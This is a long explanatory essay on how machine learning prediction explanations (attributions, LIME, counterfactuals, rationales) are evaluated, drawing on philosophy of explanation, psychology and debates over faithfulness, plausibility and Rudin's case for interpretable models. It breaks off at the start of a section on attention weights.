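# What makes a good explanation of a machine learning prediction

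## What is a prediction explanation, and why is there no agreed test of a good one?

A prediction explanation is an account of why a machine learning model gave a particular output for a particular input. Banks, hospitals and software companies use these models to score loan applications, read scans and filter messages, and the people affected often want to know the reason for a result and sometimes have a legal right to it. In the United States, for example, a lender that turns down an applicant must state its principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) notes that some researchers have proposed using automatic explanation methods to write these statements. Dozens of such methods now exist, but researchers still disagree about how to tell a good explanation from a bad one.

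Most work on explaining predictions concerns classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories. Developers train a classifier by giving a learning algorithm thousands of examples labeled with the correct category. The algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters, until the model's outputs mostly match the labels. Given a new input, the trained model computes a score for each category, usually a probability, and predicts the category with the highest score. The output includes no reason for the prediction. A person can read the handful of parameters in a very small classifier, but a modern neural network has millions or billions, and hardly any of them means anything by itself. The model whose predictions need explaining is called the task model.

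Explaining one prediction is a narrower task than understanding a whole model. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) calls the first task local and the second global. Its local example is explaining why a bank rejected a particular loan application, and its global example is identifying which features govern how galaxies form. A local explanation may hold for one applicant and fail for the next, because a feature that matters little across all cases can determine the prediction in a single case.

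### Six explanations of one film review

Take a line from a film review: "the year's best and most unpredictable comedy". Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, use it to compare explanation methods for models that process text. Their imagined task model gives a probability of 0.91 that the review is positive. (They made up this and the other model outputs below for illustration.)

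An attribution gives each word a score for its contribution to the output. "Best" might get a large positive score, "unpredictable" a smaller one and "the" a score near zero. Some attribution methods give negative scores to words that count against the prediction. The simplest method, which measures how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each word, usually shows only the size of the effect, not its direction.

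Highlighted words carry less information, because the explanation marks "best" and "unpredictable" without scoring them. Researchers call the marked part of the input a rationale, and they often get one by keeping only the few words with the highest scores in an attribution.

An if-then rule also describes the task model's output on other reviews. For example, a rule might be that if a review contains "best", the model will nearly always output "positive". A method named Anchors searches for such rules. It keeps only rules for which the prediction stays the same with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%, and among those it prefers the one that covers the most sentences.

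A similar example comes from the training data. For this review, it could be "a delightfully unpredictable, hilarious comedy", a positive review that pushed the model towards its answer. One way to find such examples is to estimate how much worse the model would do on this review if it had been trained without a given example. The reader has to work out what the two reviews have in common.

A counterfactual explanation identifies a minimal change to the input that would flip the output. Replacing "best" with "worst" lowers the probability to 0.59, so the prediction is still positive. Replacing "unpredictable" with "predictable" as well lowers it to 0.04, which flips the prediction. This flip is correct because the edited review really is negative. In another of the survey's illustrations, replacing "best" with "finest" gives a probability of 0.30, and that flip is a mistake because the meaning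 has not changed. Researchers call this kind of edit an adversarial example.

The last kind is a written reason, such as "unpredictable comedies are funny". It is the easiest kind to read, but perhaps the hardest to trust. In one common design, a separate language model, trained on reasons that people wrote, generates the sentence. Madsen and colleagues object that this model receives only the answer from the task model, so the sentence may reflect how people justify such answers rather than how the task model reached this one. A language model can also give a reason for its own answer, which is called a self-explanation.

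All six are post hoc explanations when someone produces them after the fact for a model that was not designed to be understood. The alternative is an inherently interpretable model, which is simple or structured enough that its own computation serves as the explanation. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that high-stakes decisions call for such models.

### How LIME works

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, is among the most popular attribution methods. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work on any classifier. It never looks inside the task model and only needs to feed it inputs and read the outputs. For the film review it runs like this:

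1. Describe the review as a row of eight switches, one for each word or word-piece, all of them on.
2. Perturb the review by turning random switches off, which deletes those words. Thousands of damaged copies result, such as "year's best comedy" or "the most unpredictable".
3. Query the task model with each copy and record the probability it gives for "positive".
4. Weight each copy by how close it is to the original review.
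5. Fit a small linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from the switches, using no more than a fixed number of words. Errors on close copies count for more than errors on distant ones.

The weights of that small model are the explanation. In symbols, let $f$ be the task model, $x$ the review and $g$ a candidate explanation from a family $G$ of simple models. LIME returns

$$g^{*} = \arg\min_{g \in G} \big[\, L_x(g) + \Omega(g) \,\big]$$

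The term $L_x(g)$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ near $x$, and $\Omega$ is a penalty for complexity. For linear explanations the first term is

$$L_x(g) = \sum_{z} w_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad w_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

where $z$ is a damaged copy, $z'$ is its row of switches, $w_x(z)$ is its weight, $D$ is a distance between texts and $\sigma$ sets how quickly a copy's weight falls off with distance. For text, $\Omega$ is zero up to $K$ words and infinite beyond that. Solving this exactly takes too long, so the program first picks $K$ words with Lasso, a regression technique that drives most weights to zero, and then fits the weights of those words by least squares.

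The user of the formula has to choose $\sigma$, $K$ and the way of damaging the input, and different choices can give different explanations of the same prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues also concede two limits. If the task model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, no linear imitation will be faithful. The switches may also be unable to express what the model relies on. For example, LIME explains an image by switching patches of it on and off, but no set of patches can explain a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro".

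They tested LIME in several different ways. In one test, they trained simple classifiers that used at most ten words per review, so that they knew which words mattered, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. In another, they took two classifiers that sort newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism". The first got 94.0% of held-out posts right but relied on irrelevant words such as "Posting" in the header, and it got only 57.3% right on new web pages. A version with such words removed scored lower on the posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%). Crowd workers with no machine learning background then compared explanations from the two. When the program chose a representative set of examples to show, 89% of the workers picked the classifier that did better on the web pages, compared with 75% when it chose examples at random. Other workers used the explanations to remove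 words that looked irrelevant. After three rounds of under four minutes each, the retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages.

The best-known test involved 27 graduate students and a deliberately bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Before seeing explanations, 10 students trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

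These results are encouraging, but they come from tests of different things. One test measured whether explanations recovered the words a model used, and another measured whether they helped people unfamiliar with two models choose between them. The husky test counted a fall in trust as a success because the model deserved no trust. A study that scored explanations by how much confidence they inspired would have counted the same fall as a failure.

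### What people want from interpretability

The confusion starts with the word "interpretability", according to Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. Papers treated it as one property while using it for several distinct aims:

- *Trust.* If this means only confidence that the model is accurate, then a good accuracy figure should be enough and interpretation adds nothing. If it means feeling at ease with the model, or being willing to hand over control, that is a different goal.
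- *Causality.* Researchers hope to find out what causes what in the world, although standard training only finds associations.
- *Transferability.* A model may fail once conditions change. One model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die. The pattern was real, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively, but using the model to decide who gets treated would have removed the reason for it.
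- *Informativeness.* A doctor may learn something from seeing similar past cases, even if they reveal nothing about the model's workings.
- *Fair and ethical decisions.* People subject to a decision want grounds that they can check and contest.

In Lipton's account, these all involve a gap between what training optimises (accuracy on test data) and what people care about when they use the model. The gap differs from case to case, so there is little reason to expect one kind of explanation to fill it every time.

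Lipton also separates two ways of meeting the demand. Transparency means that a person can understand how the model works, by stepping through the whole computation (which he calls simulatability), by giving each part a plain meaning, or by knowing how the training algorithm behaves. Post hoc explanation means extracting useful information from a model that may stay opaque, through text, pictures, local approximations like LIME, or similar examples. He argues that linear models and decision trees are not transparent by nature, contrary to the common view, because nobody can follow them once they have enough features or branches. A compact neural network may be easier to follow. He also warns that a post hoc method tuned to satisfy people may produce plausible but misleading reasons. People give such reasons too, and he cites reporting that admissions decisions credited to "leadership" often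 disguised discrimination.

Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, add that an account can be wrong because the model predicts poorly or because the explanation misdescribes the model. They call success on these two counts predictive accuracy and descriptive accuracy. An explanation that the wolf classifier relies on snow is descriptively accurate, and it is valuable because the model is bad at recognising wolves. They also require explanations to be relevant to their audience. A patient, a doctor and a statistician may each need a different account of the same genomics model, and all of those accounts may be correct.

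### Three levels of evaluation

Explanations with different aims need different tests. Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that much of the field relied on "you'll know it when you see it", and they sorted possible tests by how close they come to real use.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing the real task. For example, doctors diagnose patients using the explanations, and the researcher measures whether they catch more errors. The suggested comparison is how much explanations written by people help on the same task. This kind of evaluation gives the strongest evidence but costs the most, because experts are expensive and hard to recruit.

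Human-grounded evaluation still tests explanations on people, but it simplifies the task so that members of the public can do it. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output, or work out how changing the input would change the output.

Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher picks a formal proxy for quality, such as how few words an explanation uses, and computes it. This takes little effort and is easy to repeat, but somebody has to justify the proxy. A three-word explanation of the film review is shorter than a six-word one, but finding out whether it is better for anyone requires studying readers. Doshi-Velez and Kim think such proxies are most appropriate once experiments with people have validated them. They listed the links between the levels of evaluation as open problems.

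### What researchers test in practice

Nine years later, most testing still happens without people. For *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, presented at ICML, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) examined 617 explainability papers from recent editions of three leading machine learning conferences, ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, answered 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed to do. About 77% proposed a new method as their main contribution, and 56% claimed to test faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects how the task model reached its output. Only 11% claimed a user study, and 11% formally defined their goal.

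The survey counts claims and does not judge the quality of the tests. The researchers checked the language model by answering only 25 randomly chosen questions themselves. They agreed with it on 88% of them, but so small a check is weak support for any single percentage. Still, other counts also show a shortage of human testing. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a much larger collection of 18,254 papers and found 128, or 0.7%, that tested explanations on people. That figure is probably too low, because they only read papers whose title or abstract used phrases like "user evaluation". They note that even a tenfold undercount would leave the share at 7%. An earlier review they cite, of 300 papers from top conferences, found a share of one in five.

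Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used post hoc methods, about 70% of them at universities. Asked what had gone wrong, 44.1% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Nearly a quarter had not evaluated whether their explanations were correct. More than half had picked their method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 29.4% because rigorous research backed it. Choosing on convenience matters more because the methods often disagree. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues report that 84% of the people they interviewed had run into conflicting explanations in their daily work.

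Moshkovitz and colleagues therefore conclude that the field has its priorities backwards, and should give new methods less priority until it has said what an explanation is for and what would count as failure. They regard faithfulness as necessary in most cases but rarely sufficient. An explanation that a loan applicant would need to be younger may be faithful to the model but useless to the applicant. They would keep automatic measures, provided that someone has shown for a specific task that people perform it better with explanations that score better.

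They consider the objection that deep learning also advanced by trial and error, with theory trailing behind. They reply that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, because predictions got measurably better, and that explanation research has no such signal. This seems right, although their own survey complicates it slightly, since about three quarters of respondents said that explanations had helped them significantly or moderately. The researchers caution that satisfied users may have been more likely to respond, and that earlier work found practitioners enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. The survey responses are therefore weak evidence that the explanations helped.

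Agreeing on a single criterion would not end the dispute either. Shanklin and colleagues proved that any two of three existing measures of faithfulness can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order, so the choice of measure partly determines which explanation is judged better.

Researchers judge explanations by four competing criteria. By the standard of faithfulness, an attribution that ranks "best" highest is good only if "best" contributed most to the 0.91. Plausibility is how convincing or sensible people find an explanation, so "unpredictable comedies are funny" may be plausible whatever the model computed. Simulatability is how well someone can use an explanation to predict the task model's outputs, for instance on the next review. Actionability is how well an explanation enables a concrete decision or repair, such as removing "Posting" from the training data.

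## What do philosophy and psychology say a good explanation is?

Philosophers have argued since the 1940s about what separates an explanation from a description, and psychologists have run many experiments on the explanations people give and accept. Researchers debating explanations in machine learning draw on both.

### Explaining as deriving

Most later accounts react to the one in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948). Its first example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water, where the mercury briefly drops and then rises. Heat reaches the glass first, so the tube expands and the mercury sinks into the extra space. Then the mercury warms up and expands much more than the glass did. The explanation consists of facts about the situation (a glass tube, partly filled with mercury, in hot water) and general laws about how glass and mercury expand and how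 slowly glass conducts heat. Together, these facts and laws entail that the mercury will drop and then rise.

An explanation, on this account, is an argument of the form

$$C_1, \dots, C_k,\; L_1, \dots, L_r \;\vdash\; E$$

where the $C$s describe conditions, the $L$s are laws, and $E$ describes the event. Hempel and Oppenheim set four requirements. $E$ must follow logically from the premises. At least one premise must be a law that the argument needs. The premises must be testable, and they must be true. They considered asking only for premises that the evidence strongly supports, but then an explanation could be correct one year and stop being correct the next, when new evidence came in. They thought it more natural to conclude that it had never been correct. Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological account, from the Greek word for law.

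Hempel and Oppenheim's account treats explanation and prediction as the same kind of argument. We explain the drop in mercury if we find the premises after learning that it happened, and predict it if we work it out from the premises beforehand. They concluded that an explanation is not fully adequate unless it could have served to predict the event. Many everyday explanations are incomplete by that standard. For example, "The car turned over because a tire blew out at high speed" would not have allowed anyone to predict the accident.

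A trained classifier fits this scheme well. The input supplies the conditions, the parameters can serve as the laws, and the output follows from them by calculation. But for a large neural network the derivation would take billions of steps. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, argues that the full history of a model's output does not explain the output, because nobody could take in the whole history. Derivation is therefore too easy a standard for machine learning, because a complete derivation always exists in principle but is useless to a reader.

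### Predicting without explaining

The best-known objections are cases in which a derivation works but doesn't explain its conclusion. Salmon (1989) collects them in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, a history of the debate. In one, a flagpole of height $h$ casts a shadow of length $s$ when the sun is at angle $\theta$ above the horizon. Since light travels in straight lines, $s = h/\tan\theta$, and the height of the pole explains the length of the shadow. The same law gives $h = s\tan\theta$, so one can also derive the height from the shadow, but hardly anyone would accept that the shadow explains why the pole is that tall.

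Suppose a storm always follows when the reading on a barometer falls sharply. The fall predicts the storm but doesn't explain it, because atmospheric conditions cause both. Sailors before Newton could similarly predict the tides from the moon without knowing why the two were connected.

Salmon points out that the symmetry of explanation and prediction combines two claims. The first is that every prediction could serve as an explanation. The barometer and the tides count against this, and by 1965 Hempel himself regarded it as an open question. The second is that every explanation could have served as a prediction. This is hard to refute if explanations have to be deductions, since it then amounts to saying that the conclusion follows from the premises. It is harder to defend once explanations can be statistical. For example, untreated syphilis explains paresis, a late stage of the disease,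 because only untreated patients develop it. But only about 25% of them do, so the right prediction for any one untreated patient is that they will not develop paresis.

Simulatability also ties explaining to predicting, so both failures matter for it. A reader might learn a reliable sign of what the task model will output, as the sailors did with the moon, without knowing why the model gives that output. It is also possible to learn a real reason for one output and still be unable to predict the next.

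### Causes

The obvious answer to the flagpole problem is that the pole causes the shadow, not the other way round. Requiring an explanation to cite causes also handles another kind of counterexample, in which a premise is true but irrelevant. For example, John Jones regularly takes his wife's birth-control pills and does not become pregnant. No man who takes the pills becomes pregnant, so the deduction is sound, but the pills made no difference.

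Salmon first tried to capture "making a difference" with statistics. On that proposal, a factor $C$ helps explain why a member of group $A$ has trait $B$ only if it changes the probability:

$$P(B \mid A, C) \neq P(B \mid A)$$

Birth control pills do not explain why a man does not become pregnant, because his probability of pregnancy is zero with or without them. Vitamin C does not explain recovery from a cold, because almost all colds clear up within a week anyway. Untreated syphilis does explain paresis, because it raises the chance of paresis, even though that chance remains low.

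However, statistics alone cannot settle what causes what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* notes that if an event $B$ causes both $A$ and $C$, the statistical relations among the three can be exactly the same as if $A$ caused $B$ and $B$ caused $C$. Salmon later gave up the purely statistical approach and held that explaining an event means tracing the physical processes that led to it, such as the paths of two billiard balls up to their collision.

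Another tradition defines $C$ as a cause of $E$ if $E$ would not have happened without $C$. People seem to think this way. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) describes an experiment in which people watched balls collide and had to judge what would have happened without the collision. Eye tracking showed that their gaze followed the path the ball would have taken.

This definition is unusually practical for a classifier, because anyone with access to a task model can change one feature of an input and run the model again, whereas nobody can rerun a storm without the low pressure. The result is only about the model, though, not about what makes people repay their loans.

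### Why this rather than that?

Even a short list of true causes may not answer the question. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that what counts as an answer depends on who is asking and why. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such a question has three parts: the event, a set of alternatives that did not happen, and the kind of information the asker wants. Someone who asks "Why is this conductor warped?" may want to know why this one is warped and not that one, why it is warped now when it was straight before, or what the shape is for. A good answer is true and favors the event over the alternatives.

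Van Fraassen also thought that this removed the flagpole problem. He told a story about a tower whose height was chosen so that its shadow would reach a certain length, and suggested that here the shadow does explain the height. The philosophers Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon replied that the desire for such a shadow explains the height, not the shadow itself. They also objected that the theory doesn't limit what counts as relevant information, so someone could define a relation of "astral influence" and explain the time of a person's death by the positions of the planets. A defender can reply that current science rules this out, but then the limit comes from science and the theory adds little. The objections seem strong against the claim that explanation is entirely relative. They don't undermine the point about alternatives, which even supporters of the older accounts can accept, since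 naming the alternatives just makes clear what needs explaining.

Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, apply a similar view to automated decisions. A car may be red because it reflects light of certain wavelengths, because someone painted it, or because the dealer had no other color left. All three may be true, but the first suits a physics lesson and the last suits a friend who knows the owner dislikes red. They also consider an applicant who asks why a bank refused a loan and hears that "the algorithm outputted a 'no'". That may be a reason, but they compare it to telling a child "because I said so". They say a practical explanation must be relevant to the question's purpose, let the hearer act in a more informed way, and be at least approximately true.

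### What people expect, and what a refused applicant would need

Miller reviewed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He argues that researchers in explainable AI had mostly relied on their own intuitions about good explanations, although they are poorly placed to judge what laypeople find useful. He draws four conclusions about how people explain things to each other. To show what each would require, this section uses the example of a bank's task model that refuses a loan to a woman with a moderate income, two years in her job and a credit card balance close to the limit.

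People's explanations are contrastive, meaning they answer "why P rather than Q?", where Miller calls P the fact and Q the foil. "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning. In one experiment on categories, people who described robots mentioned many features, while people who explained why the robots belonged to a category concentrated on the features that set that category apart. The loan applicant could have several foils in mind. She may wonder why the bank refused her rather than approving her, why a colleague on the same salary got a loan when she did not, or why the same bank lent to her last year but not this year. The answers could be her card balance, the colleague's longer employment and the rise in her balance since last year. She cannot tell from a bare list of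 feature scores which comparison it answers. Software would need to get the foil from her or infer it, which Miller admits may be difficult. It would then only have to find the difference between two cases, which is often easier than listing every cause.

Explanations are also selective. Miller cites an analysis of a story about a fatal car crash that found over 20 events and 30 causes in a few paragraphs. People pick out one or two causes, and they favor those that are abnormal or intentional. Faulty seals explain the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger better than atmospheric oxygen does because oxygen is present at every launch, even though the seals were only a likely cause and the oxygen was a certain one. The applicant should therefore hear about her unusually high balance and not about features she shares with most successful applicants. However, in one study Miller reviews,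 people understood a song recommender best when its explanations were both correct and complete, and they liked correct but incomplete explanations least.

Probabilities alone rarely satisfy people. Miller argues that citing causes works better than citing statistics, though he does not dismiss likelihood. A student who asks why she got 50% on an exam will not be content to hear that most students scored around 50%. Telling the applicant that most people with her profile fall behind on repayments leaves her asking why they do and why the bank groups her with them. This is a problem for machine learning because a classifier may contain no deeper cause of default. The bank can then truthfully give her only a cause inside the model, such as her high balance lowering her score.

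Finally, explanations are social. The person explaining relies on beliefs about what the listener already knows, and the listener can reply. A first-time borrower, unlike a mortgage broker, may need to be told why a balance near the credit limit matters. The applicant should also be able to say that she paid off the card last week. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes a way for robots that plan to fit each explanation to what the user already believes about them.

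Most of this evidence comes from people explaining events and behavior to other people. Miller expects it to apply to explanations from artificial agents too, because people attribute human-like traits to them. That expectation is reasonable, but it needs to be tested with people using real software.

### Plausibility

If explanations are for people, we could judge them by asking people. This criterion is called plausibility, and researchers measure it in two main ways.

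The direct way is to collect ratings. Participants see an input, the prediction and an explanation, and they score how convincing or sensible the explanation seems, or they choose the better of two. The other way is to compare the explanation with a rationale that people have marked. Annotators highlight the words that they think justify the correct label, and the researcher counts how many of them the explanation also picks out. If $H$ is the set of words that people marked and $M$ is the set in the explanation, two common scores are

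$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|H \cap M|}{|H| + |M|}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|H \cap M|}{|H \cup M|}$$

$F_1$ and IoU (intersection over union) both run from 0 for no shared words to 1 for identical sets. Suppose annotators mark "best" and "unpredictable" in the film review, and an explanation highlights "best", "most" and "comedy". They share one word, so $F_1$ is 2/5, or 0.4, and IoU is 1/4. Overlap is convenient because researchers can reuse the same annotations for any number of methods.

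The case for plausibility rests on the psychological purpose of explanations. Räz holds that facts explain only if people can grasp them, at least with training or guidance. If no applicant could follow a lender's explanation, it would not help anyone challenge a decision or correct a mistake in the data. There is also experimental evidence that people are more likely to accept explanations that fit their prior beliefs, so an implausible explanation may go unused even when it is right.

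But understanding an explanation is different from accepting it, and a plausibility score can easily conflate the two. An applicant may understand that the model marked her down for her postcode and find that outrageous, but the explanation could still be very valuable to her. Overlap scores have a related defect, because annotators mark what would justify the right answer, not what the task model used. People asked to mark the evidence for "wolf" would mark the animal, so if the model had relied on the snow behind it, an explanation that correctly pointed to the snow would score close to zero. This is why researchers distinguish plausibility from faithfulness.

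People's preferences can also lead them away from the truth. In one of the experiments Miller describes, participants read about a woman with weight gain, fatigue and nausea. They preferred pregnancy as the single explanation to a combination of three separate causes. That could be sensible, since one cause is usually more likely than three occurring together. So the psychologist Tania Lombrozo told people how common each disease was, and set up cases in which the combination was more likely than the single cause. Many still chose the simpler explanation. Stating the combined probability outright weakened this preference, but the combination had to be much more likely before people chose it.

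Miller suggests that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better, if the aim is to get people to act in some positive way. This is worrying because whoever gives the explanation usually decides what counts as positive. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, warn that the giver may want trust while the receiver wants to understand, and that a malicious giver could choose explanations that discourage people from contesting a decision.

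Pictures carry a similar risk. *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (Buijsman, 2023) discusses Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma's argument that an appealing heatmap gives viewers no good reason to believe it shows how a model works internally. Buijsman thinks they overstate the problem, since a heatmap can correctly show which areas mattered. But he agrees that viewers tend to read too much into it. They see a highlighted shovel and assume the model recognized a shovel, when it may have responded to a color or a shape. High ratings of an explanation are also a poor guide to whether it helps people predict the model's outputs. Plausibility therefore helps show whether an explanation can reach its audience, but it is weak evidence of anything else.

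### Approximate models and everyday explanations

Mittelstadt and colleagues make the more basic complaint that most existing methods, including LIME, explain the task model only by producing a simplified model of it. They compare these simplified models to scientific models such as Newtonian physics, which is good enough for most engineering but breaks down at very large and very small scales. Engineers know these limits, but a loan applicant who receives a list of feature weights does not know where the weights stop being accurate, and may take them as a description of the whole system.

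They illustrate the difficulty by adapting Miller's insect example. Someone believes that a creature is a bee because it has six legs and four wings. Learning that it has three wings would not change this belief, since it has probably lost one. Learning that it has two wings might, because it could be a fly. To believe that it is a spider, the person would need to learn that it has both eight legs and no wings. A linear explanation has to give "wings" a single weight, which cannot describe all of these effects.

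For people affected by decisions, they see more promise in counterfactual explanations, which another paper, *Semantics and explanation* (2020), also regards as embodying Miller's principles. In a version that Wachter and others proposed in 2018, a program searches for an altered input $c$ that is close to the original $x$ but gets a desired output $T$:

$$\arg\min_{c}\,\max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\big(f(c) - T\big)^2 + d(c, x)$$

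$f$ is the task model, $d$ measures how different the two inputs are, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the search penalizes missing $T$. The applicant might learn that the bank would have approved her if her card balance had been $1,000 lower. Anyone with access to the model can verify this exactly by running the model on the altered input, whereas the weights are only an approximation. However, this explanation describes only one alternative, which may not interest her.

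Mittelstadt and colleagues would keep approximate models, because an expert who knows a model's limits can use it to answer many "what if" questions, whereas a counterfactual answers only one. They mostly object to giving such models to laypeople without stating where the models fail.

### Is there one right notion?

Räz doubts that all explanations are contrastive, and he argues from the position of someone subject to a decision. That person may ask which data about them went into the model. The question has no foil, but the answer partly explains the output and could also reveal an error. They may also ask what model the bank used, and then why the bank did not choose one that people can understand. A counterfactual explanation does not address these questions about the model, because it keeps the model fixed and only considers how the applicant could have been different.

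He therefore defends pluralism. Philosophers have not agreed on one theory of explanation, computer scientists use several notions of interpretability, and the theories do not correspond neatly to the notions. An experiment that Miller reports gives this view some support. Participants assigned different tasks, such as finding out what caused an organism's traits or sorting organisms into groups, preferred the kind of explanation that suited their task.

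Räz rejects the version of pluralism in which any answer the asker likes counts as an explanation. That version could make the word "explanation" meaningless. Once someone has asked which small changes to their application would have reversed the decision, the answer depends on the task model's boundary between approval and refusal, not on whether they like it.

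## Must an explanation be true to how the model decides, and can that be checked?

A refused loan applicant may accept an explanation that gets the lender's model wrong. Plausibility is therefore no substitute for faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that many papers on language-processing models confused the two or didn't say which they were measuring. They consider this dangerous. Suppose a judge sees a model's prediction that a prisoner will reoffend, along with a reason, and believes the model used that reason. A convincing but false reason may be the worst possible outcome, because it can affect the prisoner's case without giving the judge cause for suspicion.

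Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out several ways of testing faithfulness. People cannot judge it by looking at an explanation, because if they already understood the model they would not need one. Agreement with human labels is not a valid test either, since an explanation has to account for the model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. Nor does an explanation have to be faithful to help users make better decisions. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights and their decisions would improve, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

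### Three assumptions behind the tests

A developer can print out every step of a neural network's computation, but there is no agreed way to translate those steps into reasons. Researchers instead check whether an explanation has the properties they expect of a faithful one. Jacovi and Goldberg traced these checks to three assumptions, without endorsing any of them.

The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If that is true, a method is unfaithful when it gives different explanations for two models whose predictions are identical. An explanation that is itself a small model, such as a list of rules, is unfaithful when its predictions differ from the task model's outputs, and researchers call the share of outputs it matches its fidelity. When an explanation cannot make predictions by itself, some researchers measure its faithfulness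 by simulatability, which is how well a person can use it to predict the model's outputs. The assumption is doubtful, though, because two programs can sort a list by different procedures and always return the same result.

According to the prediction assumption, a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. An explanation should then stay much the same when the input barely changes and the output doesn't change. One test is to add a constant to every input value and check whether the explanation changes even though the prediction doesn't. A single failure counts against a method, but showing that the method is faithful would require checking an enormous number of inputs. The test is also hard to apply to text, because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount.

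The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Heatmaps of important words rely on this assumption, but it fails for a phrase like "not bad", where the effect of each word depends on the other.

None of these assumptions holds strictly, so researchers can nearly always find a case in which a method fails. Jacovi and Goldberg thought it was unproductive for the field to keep publishing such counterexamples. An explanation simplifies the model, so it must misdescribe the model somewhere. They wanted researchers to measure instead whether a method is faithful enough to be useful. A method might be faithful enough for classifying film reviews but not for answering questions, or reliable on some kinds of inputs but not on others. They left open how to measure this.

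### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explanations of black box models are not trustworthy enough for such decisions. She defines an explanation as a second model that imitates most of what the original does. If the imitation were completely faithful, it would equal the original, and nobody would need the original. So an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. An imitation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and users cannot trust any of its explanations because they cannot tell which ones are wrong.

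Agreement on outputs would not be enough either. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. Both are correlated with race in the data, so an imitation that predicts arrest because a person is black could match the model's outputs fairly well. It would have high fidelity but completely misdescribe the computation. Rudin thinks the news organization ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a proprietary risk score widely used in American courts. ProPublica fitted a linear model that depended on race and accused COMPAS of depending on race too, but Rudin thinks COMPAS may not use race beyond its correlation with the other factors. Her example is also a good objection to the model assumption.

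She also has practical complaints. A saliency map is a heatmap of the pixels that matter to an image classifier. The map explaining why a picture might show a Siberian husky can look almost the same as the map explaining why it might show a flute. It shows where the relevant pixels are but not what the classifier does with them. An opaque model with an explanation attached also leaves developers with two models to debug. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, and if clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms will contain an error.

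Rudin proposes using inherently interpretable models instead. She calls it a myth that this always reduces accuracy. On data with meaningful features, such as criminal records, she reports that simple and complex models usually perform about equally well. A three-rule model is as accurate as COMPAS. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin admits that companies have little reason to sell such a simple model.

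Rudin's central argument applies to explanations that try to imitate a whole model, but a counterfactual explanation can state exactly what change would have reversed a single decision without reproducing the rest of the model. Rudin could answer that such a statement leaves out most of what the applicant might want to know. Jacovi and Goldberg add that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone has tested it. They note that researchers had made this claim about attention, a component of many language models, before experiments cast doubt on it.

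The most serious reply is that many models may have no interpretable alternative. Moshkovitz and colleagues, a group that includes Rudin, prefer interpretable models where they are feasible, but accept that nobody knows how to build an interpretable version of a large language model. In such cases, explanations after the fact are often the only tool available. Rudin's case seems strong for parole and credit scoring, where the inputs are a few dozen meaningful facts, but it is of little help to someone who has to use a model whose input is free text.

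### Do attention weights explain predictions?

In the dispute over attention, two groups ran careful experiments on the same models and disagreed because they were testing different things. The models were mostly recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and produce a list of numbers $h_t$ for each word that also reflects the surrounding words. The attention component then gives each word a positive weight $\alpha_t$, with the weights adding up to 1, and the model predicts from the weighted average $\sum_t \alpha_t h_t$. Researchers often displayed the weights as a heatmap and took the darkest words to be the reasons for the prediction.

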